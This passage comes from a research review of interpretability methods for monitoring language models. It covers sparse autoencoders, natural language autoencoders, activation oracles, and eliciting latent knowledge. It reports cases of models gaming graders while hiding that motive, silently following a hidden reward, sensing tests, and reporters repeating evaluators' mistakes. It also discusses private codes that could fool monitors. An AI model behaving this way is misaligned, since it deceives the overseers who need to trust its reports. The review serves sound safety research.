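where each column of the dictionary D is the direction of one feature, z says how strongly each feature is active, and b is a constant. A typical autoencoder might have 4,096 features for activations with 768 entries but allow only 40 to be active at once. Training adjusts it to reproduce the activations as accurately as possible.

When a model has more features than its activation has entries, accurate reconstruction alone can't settle which features are active. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Suppose a model has three features: legal language at 0.5, deference at 1.0 and clarity of the passage at 0.8. It stores them in two entries, with legal language in the first and deference minus clarity in the second, so the activation is (0.5, 0.2). An autoencoder with the optimal weights gives legal language at 0.5, deference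 at 0.2 and clarity at 0. This reproduces the activation exactly, but it makes legal language look like the strongest feature when deference was. Any strengths for deference and clarity would fit equally well as long as deference was 0.2 higher.

### When the features are provably unique

The problem would disappear if deference and clarity were never active together. Cui and colleagues prove a result of this kind for activations that are linear mixtures of features, where each feature is absent with probability S independently of the others and no two features point in partly the same direction. As S approaches 1, an autoencoder with the right number of features has a unique best solution, which recovers the true features in some order. This limit is extreme, since two features almost never occur at once. Cui and colleagues allowed 32 active features when they trained autoencoders on a real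 language model.

For less sparse features, they propose giving less weight to the parts of the activation that mix many features. On Pythia-160M, this raised an automated interpretability score by 3.8 percentage points on average. The score measures how well a language model can use a short description of a feature to predict when it will be active. A higher score means the features are easier to describe, which is only weak evidence that they are the true ones.

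Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, allow several features at once but limit how often they overlap. Their theorem assumes that:

- each activation is a sum of a small, bounded number of features, with no negative amounts;
- a feature that is present is strong enough on average to detect;
- the directions of different features are nearly perpendicular;
- among the cases where one feature is present, the share that also contain any particular other feature is far below 1/√n, where n is the number of features.

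The features are then approximately unique up to order and scale, except that another solution may split one feature into several. The last condition is the most restrictive. With 10,000 features, the limit on overlap, 1/√n, is 1%. In simulations with 256 features, recovery dropped sharply as the overlap approached the limit of 1 in 16. A model that defers to professors will probably violate this condition, because its features for "professor" and "deference" will often be active together. A monitor of the hinted question most needs to separate these two features.

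Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, set a weaker requirement. Because nobody knows the true features of a real model, they ask only whether two training runs on the same data would find the same ones. They first prove that learning the same dictionary in both runs is not enough. For some dictionaries, given any continuous rule that assigns strengths to features, there is another rule that is equally accurate but activates different features. Two runs could therefore both find a "deference" feature but differ in whether it was active on a particular question.

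Their main theorem gives conditions under which both the dictionary and the strengths are nearly unique, up to order and sign:

- Both autoencoders reproduce the activations accurately.
- Features that occur in the data are distinct enough. For any combination z of the features active in two inputs, the squared length of Dz must lie between 1 − δ and 1 + δ times the squared length of z, for a small δ.
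- Features occur in varied combinations, so that no two are always present together.
- The strengths of the active features vary over a continuous range.

The disagreement between the runs goes to zero as the error in reproducing the activations goes to zero. In the example above, deference and clarity fail the second condition badly because they point in exactly opposite directions, so equal amounts of the two cancel and Dz has length zero.

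Nelson and colleagues use the theorem to make three changes to the standard design. They let features take negative values, so one feature can cover two opposite directions. They add a penalty for features that overlap too much. They also replace the single step that computes the strengths with five, since one step may be too crude to find the best combination.

The first change conflicts with Chen and colleagues' assumption that amounts are never negative, which they make because the opposite of a feature's direction often represents a quite different concept. If deference and clarity are separate concepts that happen to point in opposite directions, a feature that covers both would be wrong even though it is stable across runs.

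### How stable the features are in practice

Nelson and colleagues trained each version several times and compared the runs. In the table, the first number is the average similarity of matched features, where 1 means identical directions. The second is the share of features active in either run that were active in both. DINOv2 is a vision model.

| Version | Synthetic data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
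|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.61 / 0.11 | 0.81 / 0.40 | 0.84 / 0.52 |
| With negative values | 0.94 / 0.49 | 0.87 / 0.63 | 0.86 / 0.52 |
| With the overlap penalty too | 0.93 / 0.49 | 0.86 / 0.53 | 0.85 / 0.59 |
| With five steps too | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.80 / 0.38 | 0.81 / 0.36 |

On synthetic data with randomly chosen features, the full set of changes made the runs almost identical. On real models, the gains were much smaller, and the full set was less stable than the standard version by both measures. Each activation had 40 active features, so the standard version's score of 0.40 on Pythia means that two runs typically shared about 23 of them. Two runs of the best version shared about 31.

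The version with five steps also reproduced the real activations most accurately, so a monitor can't assume the autoencoder with the best fit has the most reliable features. Nelson and colleagues attribute the instability to the training procedure rather than the design. That explanation is plausible given the synthetic results but still untested.

Chen and colleagues tested stability on a larger language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. They designed a training method that adjusts each feature's threshold until the feature is active at a target rate, and proved that a simplified version recovers the true features when their assumptions hold and the features have random directions. In practice, the method gave more consistent features across runs than the standard one, but an older method, which penalises total activity, was even more consistent in three of four comparisons. The comparisons covered only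 the most strongly or distinctively active features, at most 0.3% of about 66,000, so they provide little evidence about the rest.

The features that differ between runs may not matter much. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that the features which recur across runs carry most of the information needed to reproduce activations and predict the model's outputs. The unstable ones have little effect and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. The paper also finds that a group of features can span the same set of directions in every run even when the individual features differ. A monitor could then rely on the group, but not on the name given to any one feature in it.

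Stability is also only a minimum requirement. If two runs disagree about the features, at least one is wrong, but they could also agree because they share the same mistake. *Dead Salmons* cites earlier research that found apparently interpretable features even in language models with random weights.

### Is a useful explanation enough?

Many researchers would reply that this doesn't matter as long as the explanation works. On this pragmatic view, an explanation is a tool for predicting and changing what a model does, and two explanations that work equally well are equally good. Méloux and colleagues consider this a reasonable position, and *Dead Salmons* largely adopts it. Physicists, for example, work comfortably with both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same results.

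The comparison with physics is less reassuring than it looks, because the two formulations agree about every possible experiment, whereas explanations of a network have usually been shown to agree only on the experiments someone has run. Suppose developers test the two-route model and find that "A alone" reproduces all its behaviour, while "B alone" passes exactly the same tests. They then delete A to stop the model following hints. "A alone" predicts that this will work, but the model goes on following hints, as "B alone" predicts.

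A pragmatist can fairly answer that the developers should have tested the deletion, since it was the change they planned to make. The difficulty is knowing which tests to run. Suppose the output now depends on B only when the prompt contains a long document, and all the developers' tests use short passages. Two explanations are available:

- The model follows hints only through A.
- The model follows hints through A, and also through B in long documents.

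The explanations agree on every test with a short passage, including tests that change A or B. They also agree on long documents when the model is unmodified. They disagree only about long documents after someone deletes A, where the first predicts that the model will stop following hints and the second that it will continue. If the developers delete A, confirm on short passages that the model has stopped following hints, and then use it to review contracts, they will be falsely assured that it is safe.

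So the pragmatic view still requires identifiability, but a narrower kind. Every explanation that passes the developers' tests must give the same answer to their question, but the explanation of the whole network needn't be unique. When the answers differ, as they do for long documents here, developers can use the disagreement to choose their next experiment. But they can compare answers only if someone has thought of a second explanation, and an ordinary search for circuits stops after finding the first.

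Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) reject the pragmatic view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that a network that generalises contains its own explanation, in the form of computations on the concepts it has learned, and that this explanation is unique. On their account, a faithful explanation must reproduce the network's outputs, and its intermediate steps must match the network's activations layer by layer.

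This is a better standard than agreement on outputs, and it would rule out many of the explanations a monitor might give for a model's behaviour. But it doesn't obviously leave only one. The neuron that could mean "not both" or "neither" had the same activations under both readings, and each reading was consistent with the rest of its circuit.

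## Do English descriptions of activations report the actual reason?

Researchers can train a language model to describe a whole activation in English, instead of assigning a meaning to each neuron or feature. An activation reader is any method that turns an activation into text. For the hinted question, it might produce "the user cites a Stanford professor, and the assistant is about to agree with him". This description is easy to understand, but a monitor would still need evidence that it is correct.

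Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so researchers can't train a model to describe activations from correct examples. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards a description if a second model can use it to rebuild the activation.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

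An autoencoder compresses its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from that code. In a natural language autoencoder, the code is English text. The system has two parts, both made from copies of the monitored model:

- The verbaliser gets a fixed prompt that asks it to describe an activation. The activation itself goes into the prompt in place of one token's usual vector. The verbaliser then writes four or five short passages.
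- The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It reads the description, and a learned linear map plus an offset turns its own activation at the last token into an estimate of the original.

Let h be the activation, scaled to length 1, z the description and ĥ(z) the estimate. Training minimises the average squared error,

E‖h − ĥ(z)‖².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation and gets more reward for those that lead to smaller reconstruction errors. If three descriptions give errors of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, training makes the third more likely.

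Researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained. To compute it, they divide the average error by the error from always guessing the average activation, then subtract the result from 1. A score of 0 means doing no better than that guess, and a score of 1 means there is no error.

This objective doesn't require the text to be readable or true. In early runs, some verbalisers produced garbled text even as their scores improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use a warm start. They give Claude Opus 4.5 text snippets and ask which features a language model would use to predict what comes next. They then train the verbaliser to write Claude's answers from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. The warm start alone explains about 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance.

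A penalty then keeps the text fluent during reinforcement learning. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes the penalty as a Kullback–Leibler divergence between the verbaliser's current next-token probabilities and those it had after the warm start. The verbaliser's reward falls as its writing drifts from the original style. After this training, the autoencoders for three Claude models explained 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance.

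### What Anthropic found with it

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method in safety audits of Claude models and checked their main findings with other methods. One case replicated earlier work on how Claude plans a rhyme. Claude had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line, the description of its activations mentioned a rabbit.

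To test this, the researchers edited the description so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and its most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The edit worked about half the time.

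This shows that the reconstructor can turn words into changes that affect the model. It is weaker evidence that the model had planned to write "rabbit", because pushing a model towards "mouse" might make it write "mouse" even if it had no plan. Replacing the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Claude Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5 with an autoencoder trained at a different layer.

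A second edit avoids part of this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed the description from "even is rewarded" to "even is penalised", the model gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change of activation. The new description didn't mention odd numbers, so this edit is better evidence that the activation held information about the reward. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

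In two other cases, the check came from outside the autoencoder:

- An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to that language long before the model used it, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They later found examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.
- A calculation tool, which the researchers had rigged, returned 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand, and an attribution graph, which estimates how internal features contribute to an output, supported this.

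Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also tested whether the descriptions could help an auditor find a hidden motive. The audited model was a version of Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that graded it, and to hide this. An automated auditor with the descriptions found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data that caused it. Without the descriptions, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

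This is an improvement, but it doesn't show that each description came from the activation it was meant to describe. The verbaliser began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights contained knowledge of the supposed flaws. It could have mentioned those flaws when describing an activation that didn't encode them. The descriptions would still help an auditor looking for the motive, but they could mislead a monitor about why the model gave one particular answer.

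### Swapping the words

Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will understand the descriptions correctly. Suppose an autoencoder for the hinted question can produce only two descriptions, "hint" and "evidence". In pair 1, the verbaliser and reconstructor use these words in their ordinary sense. In pair 2, the verbaliser swaps the words and the reconstructor swaps them back before rebuilding the activation.

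| What the model did | Activation | Pair 1 writes | Pair 2 writes | Both rebuild | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the hint | (0.96, 0.28) | "hint" | "evidence" | (1, 0) | 0.08 |
| Followed the evidence | (0.28, 0.96) | "evidence" | "hint" | (0, 1) | 0.08 |

If the two cases are equally common, the average activation is (0.62, 0.62), and guessing that average every time gives an error of 0.23. Both pairs therefore explain 1 − 0.08/0.23, or about 65%, of the variance, even though a monitor that reads Pair 2's descriptions as English gets every reason backwards.

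The same construction works for any vocabulary. Let V be the verbaliser, C the reconstructor and σ any one-to-one relabelling of texts. The new verbaliser writes σ(z) where the old one wrote z, and the new reconstructor applies σ⁻¹ before reading. The round trip is then

(C ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = C ∘ V,

so every score that depends only on the round trip stays the same. In the terms of the first section, all these pairs are observationally equivalent to anyone who measures reconstruction. Denamganaï's second result is that a monitor's success depends on whether it interprets the words in the way the pair uses them.

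A natural objection is that real training favours some relabellings over others, since the warm start teaches the pair ordinary English and the penalty discourages departures from it. Denamganaï accepts that reconstruction and usefulness to a monitor might be correlated among the autoencoders that training produces. The proof shows only that any such correlation would have to come from something other than the reconstruction score.

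The warm start grounds the verbaliser's words about the text well but its words about reasons poorly, because Claude sees only the text. Claude can check whether a passage mentions a professor, but it has to guess what another model would do with the passage. If Claude tended to write "the model defers to the professor" whenever a professor appeared, the verbaliser could learn to write this for any activation that encoded a professor, whether or not the model deferred.

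### The right conversation but the wrong details

Denamganaï then tested how much a monitor learns from real descriptions, using the autoencoders that Anthropic had released for two open models, Qwen2.5-7B (96 conversations) and Gemma-3-12B (93 conversations). For each conversation, a language model wrote short true accounts of aspects such as the topic or what the user asked for. It also wrote up to eight false versions of each account by changing one or two claims, for example from "trademark" to "copyright". A monitor had to rank the true account above the false versions.

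Some rival accounts look wrong even without evidence, so Denamganaï also scored each monitor when it was given evidence from an unrelated conversation. This score is the monitor's floor. The gain is how far the right evidence raises the score above the floor, as a share of the largest possible rise. A monitor that read Qwen's descriptions ranked the true account above 61.5% of the rivals, against a floor of 56.3%, so its gain was 5.2/43.7, or 12%.

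In an easier version, the alternatives were true accounts of other conversations. This tests identification, meaning whether the monitor can tell which conversation the evidence came from. The close rivals test discrimination, meaning whether it can tell a true account of that conversation from a false one. The results for Qwen were:

| Monitor | Identification (0.5 is chance) | Gain against close rivals | Gain when the true account is reworded |
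|---|---|---|---|
| Language model reading the transcript | 0.97 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Language model reading the description | 0.86 | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Reconstructor comparing each account with the description | 0.79 | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| Reconstructor comparing each account with the activation | 0.80 | 17.7% | 2.4% |
| Linear probe on the activation | 0.86 | 17.3% | 4.9% |

The last three monitors' gains were no longer statistically significant after rewording, so these monitors had mostly responded to the wording of the true account. The language model did better with Gemma's descriptions, gaining about 25%, but this was only a quarter of its gain from the transcript.

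The gap between identification and discrimination fits the training objective. A summary of the general subject narrows down the activation a great deal, and training never requires the verbaliser to rule out a similar but false account. However, this experiment alone doesn't show that the verbaliser lost the details. Much of the missing information may never have been in the activation, since each activation came from a single token near the end of a conversation and the linear probe also recovered few details from it.

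The transcript's near-perfect result is partly due to the test's design, because a language model had read the same transcripts to check that the rival accounts were false. It also reflects the fact that if a transcript settles whether an account is true, neither an activation computed from it nor a description of that activation can add information on that question. A description can add information only about facts the transcript leaves open, such as why the model gave its answer.

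### A hint that no description mentioned

Denamganaï's second experiment, the multiple-choice hint test from the first section, concerned such a fact. Both models answered with a single letter and no chain of thought. In some prompts, the hint pointed to an option the model hadn't chosen without it, and the model switched to that option. In the control prompts, the same hint pointed to the option the model had chosen without it. The transcripts of the two groups looked alike.

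A monitor that can identify the right answers can score well on this test without detecting whether a hint changed the model's answer. The hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, while the control hints usually pointed to a correct one. Attributing the answer to the hint whenever the hint was wrong scored 0.82 on one set of questions. Denamganaï therefore also scored the monitors on cases where every hint was wrong.

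Linear probes trained on labelled examples could distinguish the two groups using the activation just before the answer. They scored 0.73 and 0.72 on the two sets of questions for Qwen, and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma, where 0.5 is chance. But none of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. They described the question, its topic and the fact that an answer was due. No monitor that read them gained more than 8%.

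This is stronger evidence against the descriptions than the first experiment provided, because the probes show that the activations contained relevant information. But that information may not have been about the cause of the answer. The two groups differ in whether the hint agreed with the answer the model would have given anyway, so a probe could succeed by detecting disagreement between the hint and that answer. A model might also have relied on a hint that agreed with its own answer, as noted in the first section. Still, the descriptions mentioned neither the disagreement nor the hint. Denamganaï read them at only one token per prompt, so descriptions of other tokens might have mentioned either.

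### Activation oracles and the logit lens

Other activation readers get their words in different ways, so they might avoid some of these problems.

| Reader | Training | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language autoencoder | Rebuild the activation from the text | An open-ended description |
| Activation oracle | Answer questions whose answers researchers know | An answer to whatever someone asks |
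| Logit lens | None | A list of likely tokens |

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about an activation included in its prompt. It is trained on questions whose answers researchers can check, such as what a hidden instruction says or which words came just before the activation. Its training therefore compares its answers with known ones, which the autoencoder's training does not do, but only for questions that researchers can already answer. The logit lens treats an activation from the middle of the network as if it came from the last layer, and lists the tokens the model would then be most likely to write.

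Denamganaï gave monitors these readers' output instead of the descriptions. Against close rivals on Gemma, the language model gained 19% from the oracle, compared with 26% from the autoencoder. It gained at most 7% from the logit lens on either model. On the hint test, no monitor gained more than 5% from either reader.

The comparison puts the oracle at some disadvantage. Denamganaï asked it only to "Describe this text", which was not one of its training questions, and used a layer it had not been trained on. A direct question about the hint might have worked better. Denamganaï also notes that Karvonen and colleagues, who introduced the name, found that oracles could recover secrets that researchers had trained into a model but that never appeared in the conversation.

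Direct questions create a different risk because they suggest an answer. If a monitor asks whether the model deferred to the professor, an oracle can guess "yes" from the question alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could move the scores by about 10%. In one test about bypassing electronic locks, an oracle invented an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names.

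Any reader based on a language model can also fill gaps with its own knowledge. Denamganaï cites Millicent Li and colleagues, who found that text alone was enough to solve existing tests of activation readers, and that the readers' descriptions often reflected their own knowledge instead of the monitored model's. Passing such a test is therefore weak evidence that a reader extracted the answer from the activation.

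### Private codes

The relabelling argument shows that a verbaliser and reconstructor could share a private code. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) looked for such codes in small artificial worlds where the true content of every activation was known. Each text filled the blanks in a fixed story or marketplace template. In all five runs with standard training, the pair came to rely on false wording to rebuild activations.

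For example, a verbaliser might write "red" whenever the seller is Ann, even if nothing in the text is red. The reconstructor can learn that "red" means Ann, and the false word then improves the score. In one run, the verbaliser used its word for a blank as this kind of code. The model had not yet read that blank when it produced the activation, so the word could not have reported the blank's content.

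Dingeto tested whether these codes were private by giving the descriptions to a reconstructor that had never trained with the verbaliser. In the coded parts of the descriptions, the share of claims that reconstruction depended on fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. Reconstruction still depended on the true claims, so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse at reading.

There is much less evidence of such codes in full-sized autoencoders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and reconstruction got only slightly worse. These tests would expose a code that depends on exact wording or order, but not necessarily one that consistently swaps meanings, because a good translation would preserve the swap.

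Denamganaï repeated the first experiment, pairing each model's descriptions with the other model's reconstructor. For Qwen's descriptions, Gemma's reconstructor did about as well as Qwen's own. For Gemma's descriptions, Gemma's own reconstructor gained 12 percentage points more when the true accounts kept their original wording, so Gemma's describer and reconstructor seem to share some private conventions. But monitors struggled with close rivals for both models, so private conventions don't explain the main failure.

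### Invented details

The more common problem is confabulation, in which the verbaliser writes fluent but false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the false details usually fit the text's general theme. For example, a description of a text about Korean history might name a real chronicle that the text never mentions.

Dingeto tested how much the reconstruction score depends on such details. He replaced each of 1,517 specific claims in descriptions of Qwen's activations with a false alternative. Only about 2% of the changes clearly reduced the score. The true share is probably higher, because the test often misses claims that matter. In a related check, Dingeto could recover a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But the descriptions still worked after paraphrasing and failed when Dingeto hid their content words, so most of the score seems to come from the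 general subject.

The starting summaries matter too. Denamganaï recounts an experiment in which researchers trained one autoencoder for Qwen normally and another from deliberately implausible summaries. The two explained 70% and 68% of the variance, but a language model judged 7.6% of the normal one's claims plausible and only 0.7% of the other's. Reinforcement learning had reduced the normal one's share from 21% to 7.6%. The relabelling argument allows autoencoders with nearly equal scores to differ greatly in accuracy, and training produced two that did.

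*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined the problem on a larger scale. For the four open-model autoencoders that Anthropic released, between 76% and 93% of the descriptions' claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. In one example, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description conveyed that the passage was about a real name, but offered three wrong ones: Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

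These descriptions were still informative enough that a language model given only the description could pick the correct continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. The error rates may also be somewhat higher than the true rate of false statements about the model, because a correct statement about what the model planned to write would count as unsupported if the text didn't contain it.

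Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders on three models and found that confabulation generally rose as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of confabulation in the Claude models. The models and the ways of judging claims differed, so the results don't directly conflict. Neither result suggests that training for better reconstruction will remove false claims.

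### Rewarding a range of possible activations

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to requiring the reconstructor to make a single best guess. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The description "horizontal" correctly rules out two of the four. But if the reconstructor guesses (1, 0), its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, which averages 2. Without the description, the possible errors for the same guess are 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2, so the verbaliser gets no reward for providing true and useful information.

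Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor both the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and trains it to remove the noise. Suppose noise has turned (1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5), which is equally close to (1, 0) and (0, 1). The word "horizontal" now rules out (0, 1), so a description that includes it earns a reward. Over many levels of noise, the reconstructor learns the full range of activations compatible with a description.

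| Model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, standard training | Flow-NLA | Accuracy on questions about the text, standard training | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

This is a clear improvement with little loss of information, but most claims are still unsupported. The relabelling argument also still applies, because a denoising reconstructor can undo a swap of words as easily as one that makes a single prediction. Flow-NLA therefore rewards descriptions that narrow down the activation better, but it doesn't check what the words mean to a human.

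### Training the monitored model to be readable

Dingeto's repair changes the monitored model. In a method called RECAP, simple linear classifiers train alongside the model and try to read chosen facts from its activations. The total loss is

language-modelling loss + w × classifier loss,

where w sets how much readability matters. The model is therefore under pressure to store these facts in a form that a linear classifier can read. The correct answers come from outside the model, so they also anchor the meaning of each classifier's output.

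In the artificial worlds, new autoencoders trained on these models described the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. Results were less complete on Pythia-160M, a small language model. Dingeto chose 64 words and trained the model so that a classifier could detect whether they had occurred recently. The share of correct words in the descriptions rose from 6% to 44%.

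A newly trained probe was more reliable than the descriptions. It scored 0.965 at separating true claims about the chosen words from false ones on the model with the extra training, and 0.823 on a model without it. Dingeto then simulated an adversary that inserted into a description the false words that lowered the reconstruction score least. This removed about 87% of the usual penalty for a false claim. The probe still scored 0.95 on the model with the extra training, but only 0.51, or about chance, on the model without it.

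RECAP helps only with facts that someone has chosen in advance and can label. Developers could label whether a prompt mentions a professor, but they could label whether the professor's opinion caused the answer only where they had already found the cause. For other cases, a monitor would depend on the classifier generalising. The readable facts may also play no part in the model's behaviour. When Dingeto replaced the activations that stored the chosen facts, the model's behaviour barely changed.

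### Pointing to a state without explaining it

Even a true description of what an activation contains might omit what the activation does. Šekrst and Geld illustrate this with an invented description that has two parts: the state responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the state, and the second characterises its role, which is the part a monitor needs.

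The reconstructor may need only the first part. If so, deleting the second part would leave the score unchanged. Replacing it with a false purpose, such as estimating the reader's social class, would lower the score only to the extent that the new words made the reconstruction less accurate. For the hinted question, "the prompt cites a professor, and the model trusts him" might produce no better a reconstruction than "the prompt cites a professor, and the model ignores him".

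Words about a state's role do affect the reconstruction. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalised", they got a different activation, and the model behaved differently. Šekrst and Geld agree, but they point out that the evidence about the state's role came from intervening on the model and watching its answers. Any other words that led to the same estimate would have received the same reconstruction score.

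They apply a similar argument to descriptions that suggest a model knows it is being tested. Anthropic found such descriptions on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The rate also fell when researchers made tests more realistic, and changed as expected when they altered the model's activations. These checks show that the descriptions track some difference between tests and ordinary use. But a state that represents "this prompt looks artificial" could produce the same pattern, even if the model had no belief about being tested.

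This argument is convincing against using a reconstruction score as proof of a reason. It is less convincing as a general objection to the descriptions, because researchers can test a specific claim about a state's role. Šekrst and Geld propose a test in which a researcher edits only the words about that role and runs both versions of the description through the reconstructor. If the two estimates are the same, the score is no evidence for those words. If they differ, the researcher adds the difference to the model's activation and checks whether the behaviour changes as the words imply.

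The second step has the same weakness as the rhyme experiment, because adding an activation can create an influence that wasn't there before. To test whether the model's trust in the professor caused its answer, the researcher should also remove the state that supposedly represents this trust and see whether the answer changes.

### Using themes as leads

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't recommend taking individual claims at face value. They read the descriptions for general themes, give more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, and look for confirmation elsewhere. Their data give some support to these habits. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and true claims recurred more often than false ones. But they could measure this only for claims about the text, and the habits may work less well for claims about the model's reasons.

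The strongest case for the descriptions is that they can suggest explanations nobody had considered. An auditor who saw a model answer in Russian might not think to check whether it represented the user as a native Russian speaker. The descriptions raised this possibility, and the researchers could then search the training data. A wrong lead wastes only the time spent checking it, so descriptions that are often wrong can still be useful if the checks are good.

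Šekrst and Geld reply that good checks are least available where they matter most. In the auditing game, researchers knew the hidden motive because they had put it there, but nobody has that knowledge about a deployed model suspected of deception. Šekrst and Geld suggest that people reporting a description should separate the words that identify a state from those that explain its role, and mark untested explanations as hypotheses. They also suggest publishing the error rate for checkable claims and treating it as the minimum to expect for claims that can't be checked.

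Monitors should be especially careful about drawing conclusions from what a description leaves out. In one of Anthropic's tests, the descriptions showed less awareness of being tested than the model's own writing did, partly because the researchers read only 50 tokens from each long response. In Denamganaï's hint experiment, none of the 1,095 descriptions mentioned the hint, even when it had changed the answer, so a monitor that took the omission as evidence that the model had ignored the hint would have missed every such case.

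## Can a monitor be trained to report facts nobody can check?

The activation oracles in the last section learned from questions whose answers researchers already knew. Developers could try the same approach with the reasons for a model's answers. They would train a reporter to answer the question "Did the professor's remark decide this answer?" The reporter could be the monitored model itself or a second model that reads its activations. In some cases developers know the correct reply, for example because they replaced the passage with irrelevant text. They would reward correct replies in those cases, then ask the reporter about cases they can't check.

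### Two reporters with the same score

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the main difficulty with this plan in 2021, which they called the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The developers want the reporter to learn to report what it believes about the cause of the answer, but it could instead learn to predict what they would conclude if they examined the case themselves. Either kind of reporter gets the same score whenever the developers' conclusions are right.

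Suppose the monitored model then follows a hint but writes a convincing derivation from the passage. The honest reporter outputs "hint", while the other outputs "evidence" because the derivation would persuade the developers. The developers can't tell which reporter they have by adding more training cases of the original kind, since both give the same output in all of them.

Economists have ways to pay people to reveal their private beliefs, but these methods don't solve this problem. A scoring rule can make it most profitable for a weather forecaster to report her honest probabilities, but someone has to see the weather before paying her. A monitor has to stay honest even when nobody will ever learn the answer or reward its honesty.

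### Honesty in a causal diagram

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, formalise the problem with a causal influence diagram, a causal graph that also marks decisions and rewards. For the hinted question, it might look like this:

```
reason Y ──→ transcript and activations ──→ reply D ──→ reward U
                          │                                ↑
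                          └─────────→ verdict E ───────────┘
```

Here Y is the reason for the monitored model's answer, D is the reporter's reply, and E is the developers' verdict on what the reason was. An arrow into D or E shows what the reporter or the developers can see. The developers can't see Y, so no arrow leads directly from Y to E or U. The developers may learn less than the reporter from the same evidence, as when a drone streams its laser-scanner readings to a person who can't interpret them.

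Friedl and colleagues then separate two properties of a reply:

- It is truthful if it gives the actual value of Y.
- It is honest if it gives the value that the reporter considers most probable, given what it can see.

A football referee can be honest without being truthful. He might trust linesmen who are right 99% of the time and repeat one of their mistakes, or he might wrongly suspect them of taking bribes and overrule a correct call.

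Honesty in this sense only requires the reporter to give its best guess. A reporter that assigns 55% probability to "hint" and 45% to "evidence" is honest if it answers "hint", but the monitor gets no information about how close the two probabilities were.

Friedl and colleagues call an agent robustly capable if it acts optimally however the distributions in the diagram change. Richens and Everitt had shown that such an agent must have learned the true causal model of its environment, at least when its decisions affect only its reward. Friedl and colleagues use this result to show when honesty and truthfulness coincide. As the agent becomes more capable, its probabilities approach the true ones. If the evidence settles Y completely, the agent's best guess must be the true value once the error in its probabilities is below one half.

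The condition that the evidence determines Y is hard to meet, because it fails whenever two possible reasons for the model's behaviour would produce the same observations. Rewarding true replies still encourages honesty in that case, since the monitor maximises its expected reward by giving its best guess. But developers can reward true replies only when they know which replies are true.

### Evaluators who make predictable mistakes

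If developers sometimes label cases wrongly, a reporter that can predict their mistakes scores higher in training by repeating them. Friedl and colleagues call mistakes learnable if, in some training situation, the developers' most probable label differs from the most probable truth, given what the reporter sees.

For example, suppose the hint decided the answer in 90% of cases where the transcript contains a derivation from the passage but the activations suggest deference. The table compares developers who are misled by the derivation 95% of the time with developers who mislabel 10% of cases at random.

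| Reply | Probability that it is true | Probability of reward, persuaded developers | Probability of reward, random mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hint" | 90% | 5% | 82% |
| "Evidence" | 10% | 95% | 18% |

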